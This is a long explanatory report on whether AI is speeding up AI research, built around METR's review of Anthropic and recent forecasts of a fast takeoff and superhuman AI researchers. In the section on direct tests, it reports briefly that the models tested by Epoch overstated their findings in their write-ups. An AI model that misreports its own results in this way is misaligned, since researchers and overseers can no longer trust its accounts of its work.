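Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models don't fit that account. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

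There may have been both a jump and a steeper slope. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also becomes 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep. A jump could come from training an unusually large model, which would be weak evidence about how fast researchers work. The steeper slope is therefore more relevant to labour uplift, and dprkay's estimate of it is smaller than METR's central estimate.

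#### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.18 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest, while another favoured a factor unrelated to AI that Anthropic redacted from the report. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

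Readers can't judge the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might limit further acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year, but the public can't check that conclusion either.

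METR disclosed other problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capability work. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The access revealed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of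 catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had not expected to find much acceleration, so it is less likely to have interpreted its results wishfully. Several forecasters moved their dates for powerful AI earlier after reading the report. METR's main caveat about what it measured is that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and not to "messy" ones (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

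### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. The estimate depends on three assumptions besides the doubling.

Cotra assumes that capability depends on effective compute. Since growth in training compute hasn't sped up, better methods have to account for the whole speed-up in capability. To double the overall rate of progress, methods must improve three times as fast if they normally contribute half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

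Cotra also assumes that labour and computing for experiments are equally important, so methods improve at a speed proportional to √(labour × computing). With no extra computing, researchers need four times as much labour to double that speed and nine times as much to triple it.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose methods normally become three times as efficient each year but have improved at twice that pace for the past six months. They are now 3 times as efficient as they were six months ago, instead of 1.73 times. If the returns to research effort, r, equal 1, the next improvement takes 1.73 times as much effort as it normally would by this date. Keeping up the doubled pace therefore takes 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 times the normal total effort. With no extra computing, that requires a labour uplift of 3.46², or 12.

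Cotra's own estimate is a tenfold uplift, roughly, though she considers substantially more or less plausible. A tenfold uplift here means that researchers think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast, as if they lived through ten days for each day outside the company. This is more demanding than a tenfold increase in staff, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

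A small change in METR's estimate would change the result a lot. The table applies only the assumptions about computing for training and experiments. It assumes that methods normally account for half of all progress and that AI causes 80% of the acceleration.

| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Speed-up of methods due to AI | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
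| 1.4 times | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1.9 times | 2.4-fold | 6-fold |
| 3 times | 4.2-fold | 18-fold |

Accounting for ideas becoming harder to find would raise every figure in the last column. Even without that adjustment, the values METR considers possible imply an uplift of between twofold and 18-fold.

A different formula leads to a much lower requirement. Kwa (2026), also of METR but writing in a personal capacity, cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research is proportional to

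labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

By this formula, an uplift of 3.5 is enough to double the speed of research. The formula gives labour a weight close to Cotra's one-half, so most of the gap between 3.5 and 10 comes from Cotra's other assumptions: that methods must make up for training compute that hasn't sped up, and that ideas have become harder to find. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but the size of their effects is uncertain. For instance, if the acceleration began only recently, researchers have had little time to use up the easier ideas.

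Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift matches reports from Anthropic staff surprisingly well. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji reactions, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The match adds little support for the tenfold estimate, since equally defensible inputs could have produced a very different number.

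### Late to reasoning models?

Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 because the company caught up with something OpenAI had done earlier. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist made this argument after METR's report came out, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. On this account, the industry-wide trend break of 2024, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, was an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such break that year. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the public index without internal data.

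On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before it sped up, so it is still improving slightly faster and has taken the lead. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024 to cause it. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should explain Anthropic's similar acceleration differently.

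The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account fairly well. Other companies also have capable coding agents, so if the agents were the main cause, progress elsewhere should have sped up too. METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, when the slope changed. Its finding about training compute doesn't rule out the catch-up explanation, because a company can move compute from ordinary training to reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute any faster.

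METR's 80% figure counts against the catch-up explanation, but only to the extent that one trusts METR's reading of redacted evidence. METR saw how much computing Anthropic used for each kind of training, so it could have checked for a late move to reinforcement learning. Both accounts could also be right. Reinforcement learning may have steepened the slope in 2025, and AI's help may then have kept it from flattening. This is compatible with METR's view that AI's share grew over the year.

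Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- Reinforcement learning gives a one-time change of slope, which should stay constant or flatten once it takes up most of the training budget. If AI is the cause, the slope should keep rising as the models get better at research.
- OpenAI should show another acceleration if AI is the cause, because its researchers use coding agents heavily too. If reinforcement learning is the cause, it has already had its speed-up.
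- Faster research should also improve pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning happens later, so scaling it up wouldn't reduce the computing needed to reach a given prediction error.

An acceleration would take time to detect from the slope. According to dprkay, METR's line for Anthropic now rises by 29 points a year. If that slope increased steadily by half over the next year, the index would be only about 1.8 points above the current straight line after six months, barely more than the 1.6 to 1.7 points between what dprkay takes to be versions of the same model. After a full year the difference would be about 7 points, which should be easier to detect.

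Data on pretraining could give an answer much sooner. Anthropic has the relevant figures, and METR saw its estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things, but couldn't publish them.

### Can AI do the research itself?

Direct tests of AI as an independent researcher have produced much weaker results than one might expect from METR's estimate. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such methods.

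In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the agents' papers.

These tests are small, covering one method and two questions. They also don't measure labour uplift, since a researcher can work much faster with an AI that has no good ideas of its own. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding up an idea took a day or two, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's staff described "signs of life".

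The tests make a tenfold speed-up harder to believe. Suppose a researcher needs half a day to choose an experiment and interpret its result, and two days to implement it. If AI made the implementation instant, each experiment would take half a day instead of two and a half, a fivefold speed-up. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to halve the time spent on choosing and interpreting, where it seems weakest. If AI let researchers run more experiments without helping them choose better ones, the average value of an experiment might also fall.

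Data from inside other companies suggest the same. Naam's comparison of forecasts with real work implies that the longest tasks AI can complete 80% of the time would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. It may be ahead, and by October it had unreleased models that neither Epoch nor Kirgis and colleagues tested. But its models would have to be very far ahead to run whole research projects.

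### Code counts and staff surveys

Anthropic publishes several measures of its own, including the share of code merged into its software that Claude writes. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that this share was more than 80%. By September it was over 90%, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

The amount of code has also risen steeply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was 8 times its earlier level, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The securities filing reports more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter.

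#### From lines of code to labour uplift

Kwa worked out what the eightfold increase would mean if the new code were as good as the old. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, code output has risen by a factor M, and AI doesn't help with anything else. In the simplest model, the labour uplift is

U = M^β.

If researchers spend half their time coding, the uplift U is √8, or about 2.8. At this level of output, U depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments, and it stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of cases. If other work is a bottleneck, an eightfold increase in code is possible only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for the other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more of their time on it, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough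 to explain the increase.

But the new code probably isn't as good. AI may speed up routine code much more than the difficult parts, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code is also wordier. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this, using a central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines, lowers the uplift to about 2.

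Some new code serves little purpose, however long it is. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a whole statistical analysis for a single check and writing a program that draws the connections between all the tasks in a project. People do such things because they now take little effort. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and thinks AI's help with other work could raise the total.

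The simple formula gives an uplift of 6.7 for the 45-fold increase. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 2.8 times as fast, well above the speed-up METR attributes to AI. Research can take months to affect finished models, which may explain part of the difference. The code count also rose fivefold between two quarters, which suggests that the newest code is worth much less per line or that Anthropic counted it differently.

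#### Research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so errors in those ratings affect it directly.

Even if the share were accurate, we couldn't calculate the speed-up from it alone. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people needed no time to supervise it, they would finish in 74% of the time, about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up would be larger if Claude also helped with the rest, and smaller if people had to correct its work or if Claude led projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

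#### What staff believe

Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines of code, but people find it hard to judge their own productivity. In the early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Many of them were new to the tools, so Anthropic's staff may judge better, and the models have improved enormously since. Still, an error that large can make a slowdown look like a speedup.

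Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In METR (2026), engineers and researchers typically said that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. The two estimates can differ because finishing a low-value task faster adds little to the value of someone's work.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to the company as having its employees do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The essay described this as very unlikely. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative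 one.

A randomised trial would be more reliable, but many developers now won't join a study that might forbid them from using AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and randomly choosing the model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

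If Opus 4.6 had already doubled researchers' productivity, and the same ratio held for all their work, Fable 5 would bring the uplift to about 3.6-fold. It is doubtful that the ratio holds for all their work, because making a script run faster is an unusually favourable task for AI, since a computer can measure every improvement. On Anthropic's test of making training code faster, its models' speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, a far larger change than anyone has found in the pace of research as a whole.

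## How are forecasts of fast takeoff made, and how well have they done?

To put a date on a fast takeoff, forecasters have to estimate how much AI still has to improve and how quickly it will. The speed is harder to estimate because AI may accelerate its own development. The most detailed public forecasts therefore use simulations in which each gain in capability changes the pace of research. Their predicted dates have moved by several years since 2025, first later and then earlier.

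### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report extended a method that Cotra had used in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train AGI, using comparisons with the human brain, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets allow larger training runs. Cotra's median date for AGI becoming possible was 2050.

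Cotra assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, those rates depend on research spending, which rises as AGI gets closer, and on AI itself, which takes over part of the research before it can do all of it. The model works roughly like this:

1. Estimate the training requirement for AGI. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020.
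2. Estimate how much less effective compute is enough for AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times less.
3. Interpolate between these two points to find the share of tasks AI could do at every level in between.
4. Calculate how much that automation speeds up research on chips and algorithms, update effective compute, and repeat.

The takeoff lasts as long as effective compute takes to cross the 10,000-fold gap. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly 100-fold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at 100-fold. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

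Estimates of how much more computing it takes to train AI that can do all human tasks than AI that can do 20% of them are mostly guesswork. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs about ten times as much computing to train. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human tasks even with the right training, the gap might be as small as tenfold, which fivefold annual growth would cross in 17 months. But AI also has unusual strengths, such as memory and tirelessness. These might let it do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest, which would make the gap larger.

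Davidson gave these probabilities in 2023, on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | AI research only | All cognitive tasks, if AGI needs 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The takeoff for AI research alone is slower because Davidson expected AI to automate its own field first, so the period measured starts earlier, when AI is helping less. A lower training requirement makes takeoff faster, partly because developers would reach AGI while they could still enlarge training runs by using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson called the probabilities "not robust", especially the one for three months.

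With its original inputs, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computing but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold gain. With newer data, the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier, but its takeoff probabilities remain untested.

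### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its own model in December 2025. It sets the requirement for advanced AI using measured performance instead of comparisons with the brain. Its main milestones are:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
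| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The original version uses METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. The forecaster chooses how long a task AI would have to complete reliably, and the model calculates how much effective compute that requires. It then simulates when a leading company will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

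The model's forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. In December 2025, with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its builders, the forecast for the Automated Coder was 2034 if time horizons grew exponentially, five years later than if they grew faster than exponentially. With the recent doubling time of about four months, even the exponential trend gave 2030.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added other ways to set the requirement for full automation, including AI companies' revenue. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, since an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. If uplift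 were 3 and this quantity doubled every six months, uplift would reach 5 after six months, 9 after a year and 17 after 18 months.

#### How automation becomes faster progress

After coding, the model tracks *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run. Better coding lets the company run more experiments until computing power limits the number, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model then uses research effort in the standard feedback equation to calculate how quickly software improves.

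AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. Suppose a company has five researchers whose experiments are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units, an average of 4. An AI whose experiments are worth 2 raises the average only to 4.2. An AI that matches the second-best researcher raises it to 5.2, and one that matches the best raises it to 10. From then on, every doubling of the AI's taste doubles the value of the company's experiments. Progress can therefore speed up only slightly while AI surpasses most of the staff, then much more once it surpasses the best of them.

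Whether this continues depends on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under the central settings of Eli Lifland, another of the model's builders, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each took at most about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take 7.4 months in the central case and 2.8 months when each takes 70% as long as the last. More computing and better coding would shorten both times.

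### The November 2026 revision

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest on the team, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies chose to slow down substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

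They infer from METR's estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, since the company's pace has doubled but would have become only 1.2 times as fast without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026. METR considers overall speed-ups from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, which would imply an AI effect of 1.2 to 2.1 times if AI's share of the speed-up stays the same.

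Lifland and colleagues used several methods to find a new date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Model refitted to a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
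| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Davidson also gives some time in 2027, but only on the assumption that a software intelligence explosion happens.

The refitted model gives the earliest date for two reasons. It includes the possibility that automation will speed up progress further, which the simple extrapolations leave out. The refit also kept only the simulations in which AI's effect reached 1.7 by November, and most of those have unusually high AI research taste. In the median one, AI's research taste had already matched a typical human researcher's by September 2026. When the team also required the effect to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

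The possible date for research uplift per index point is December or July, depending on the starting assumption. The December date follows from treating staff reports of past uplift as accurate. The July date follows from assuming that there was no meaningful automation a year ago, so all the speed-up has happened since then and the trend is steeper.

Keeping only simulations that match a measurement treats the measurement as certain. Suppose a forecaster thought a large AI effect had a 4% chance, and that a report like METR's is five times as likely if the effect is large as if it is small. The report would then raise the chance to 17%, and it would have to be 24 times as likely to raise the chance to 50%. A forecaster who doubts the model itself can reasonably update further, and Lifland and colleagues think their model was wrong. But most of the methods in the table rely on METR's findings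 or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement on 2027 adds less confidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would.

#### The case against 2027

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that evidence about AI research is of little use for predicting the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Faster improvement in Anthropic's models is no reason for anyone who already expected a delay there to change their mind.

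The second objection is that METR didn't rule out increased computing for experiments as a major cause of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling this computing makes research 1.37 times as fast, which Tadepalli calculates would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If METR's other causes don't already include this effect, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.35. Tadepalli thinks extra computing is likely, because a company should give its researchers more experiments to run when they become more productive.

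Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report, because if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so it underestimates AI's total effect. Still, people may answer more carefully when they have to name what they would give up.

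These objections weaken the case for superintelligence in 2027 more than the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody tried to slow down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people are now changing their forecasts when they should have done so months ago, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

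### AI 2027 compared with events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The blogger titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that, unlike similar stories, the scenario was presented as a forecast backed by rigorous modelling. It's therefore fair to check both its predicted events and its modelling, although the team has said the scenario was faster than its median forecast.

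*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a change predicted to take 12 months would take more than 18. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
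| OpenAI's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming score started at 72%, so it made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario's published graph of time horizons contained an error, so there are two results for that measure. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's actual model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve. The 65% figure also depends on how one combines the results. Averaging all the predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

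Most of the scenario's descriptions of events were more accurate than its numerical forecasts. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 came true about a month late. The reviewer admitted that these were the easiest ones to verify. One was that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice, which was already a fairly safe prediction in April 2025.

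The most important number for a takeoff forecast is how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure made the scenario look more accurate than it was, because the team's own estimate of this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Nine months after the grading, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Real improvement in AI explains part of this reversal, though the difficulty of measuring the speed-up may also have contributed.

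Data from inside AI companies are less favourable to the scenario. Naam compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and calculates that the original scenario implies tasks 111 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those measured at Google. If task lengths double every 131 days, a 111-fold shortfall is a delay of nearly two and a half years. So far, the scenario has predicted practical autonomy too early and revenue about right, and it may have predicted the acceleration of research at one company too late.

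### What the revisions reveal

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The team's model gives medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder in 2030 and a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
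| November 2026 | The whole team expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The move to later dates in 2025 came mostly from changes to the model, not from new evidence about AI. With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder up to five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from reducing the effect of early automation. The old model wrongly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help. In November 2026, AI turned out to help with research more than the corrected model had predicted, so fixing these mistakes had made the model more coherent but less accurate on that point.

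The move to earlier dates in the spring shows how sensitive the method is to its inputs. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If AI can reliably do one-hour tasks and a working year has 2,000 hours, a simple exponential trend puts the Automated Coder 69 months away with the old inputs and 44 months away with the new ones. Kokotajlo's actual forecast moved by a little over a year, because the model isn't a simple exponential.

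Even good forecasters sometimes make large revisions. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, an event rated at 10% should later reach 50% no more than one time in five. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, so a rise like November's should be unusual but not astonishing. His range was also very wide, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2085 or later. Revisions in both directions suggest that the team isn't simply biased towards early dates. They also show that its median dates can easily be wrong by several years, even when the event is only a few years away.

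Other forecasters have also made errors in both directions. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on easily checked programming tasks were about 20 times METR's figures, rather than the roughly four times its author had expected. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, expecting 88% when the result was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

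Old forecasts based on computing power may prove surprisingly accurate. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec, using the same kind of reasoning, had predicted 2010 and then changed the date to 2040.

### Where other forecasters disagree

Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of all jobs was 2116. The first milestone should nearly imply the second, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't worked out a consistent view. In late 2025, a combined forecast from the websites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

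In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see more of the latest systems but also work among people who expect rapid progress.

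Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. The extrapolation depends on compounding, because a company that stays at twice its old pace makes only two years of ordinary progress each year.

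Christiano, a leading advocate of gradual takeoff in 2018, told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* that he now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. This forecast is compatible with his earlier view that progress would be continuous, but it requires the feedback loop to become powerful within months.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030 and called 2027 plausible. He said that earlier in the year he would have put it at least "the better part of a decade" away. METR's report and AI's rapid progress in mathematics influenced him. His forecast assumes that AI research will follow the same path as mathematics and that automated research would quickly produce expert ability in every other field.

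Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI on the blog Interconnects, is more cautious about forecasts from within the industry. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern, and recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. He accepts that companies now get useful work from thousands of AI agents, but sees a large gap between that and extinction. His argument is a reason to discount a sudden shift in opinion among people who talk to one another, but it isn't evidence against the measurements behind the shift.

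Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change and has debated the question with Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doesn't think current evidence justifies much confidence that such an explosion would last through many rounds of improvement. His median date for full automation is 2040.

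The forecasters' median dates make their disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose two forecasters agree that, without a software explosion, full automation is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2055. One gives a 15% chance of an explosion before 2030 and the other gives 55%. The first forecaster's median is 2040 and the second's is before 2030, a gap of more than ten years, even though they disagree about only one probability.

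Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions that people can check at the end of 2027. Erdil expects that AI will by then be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the same date.
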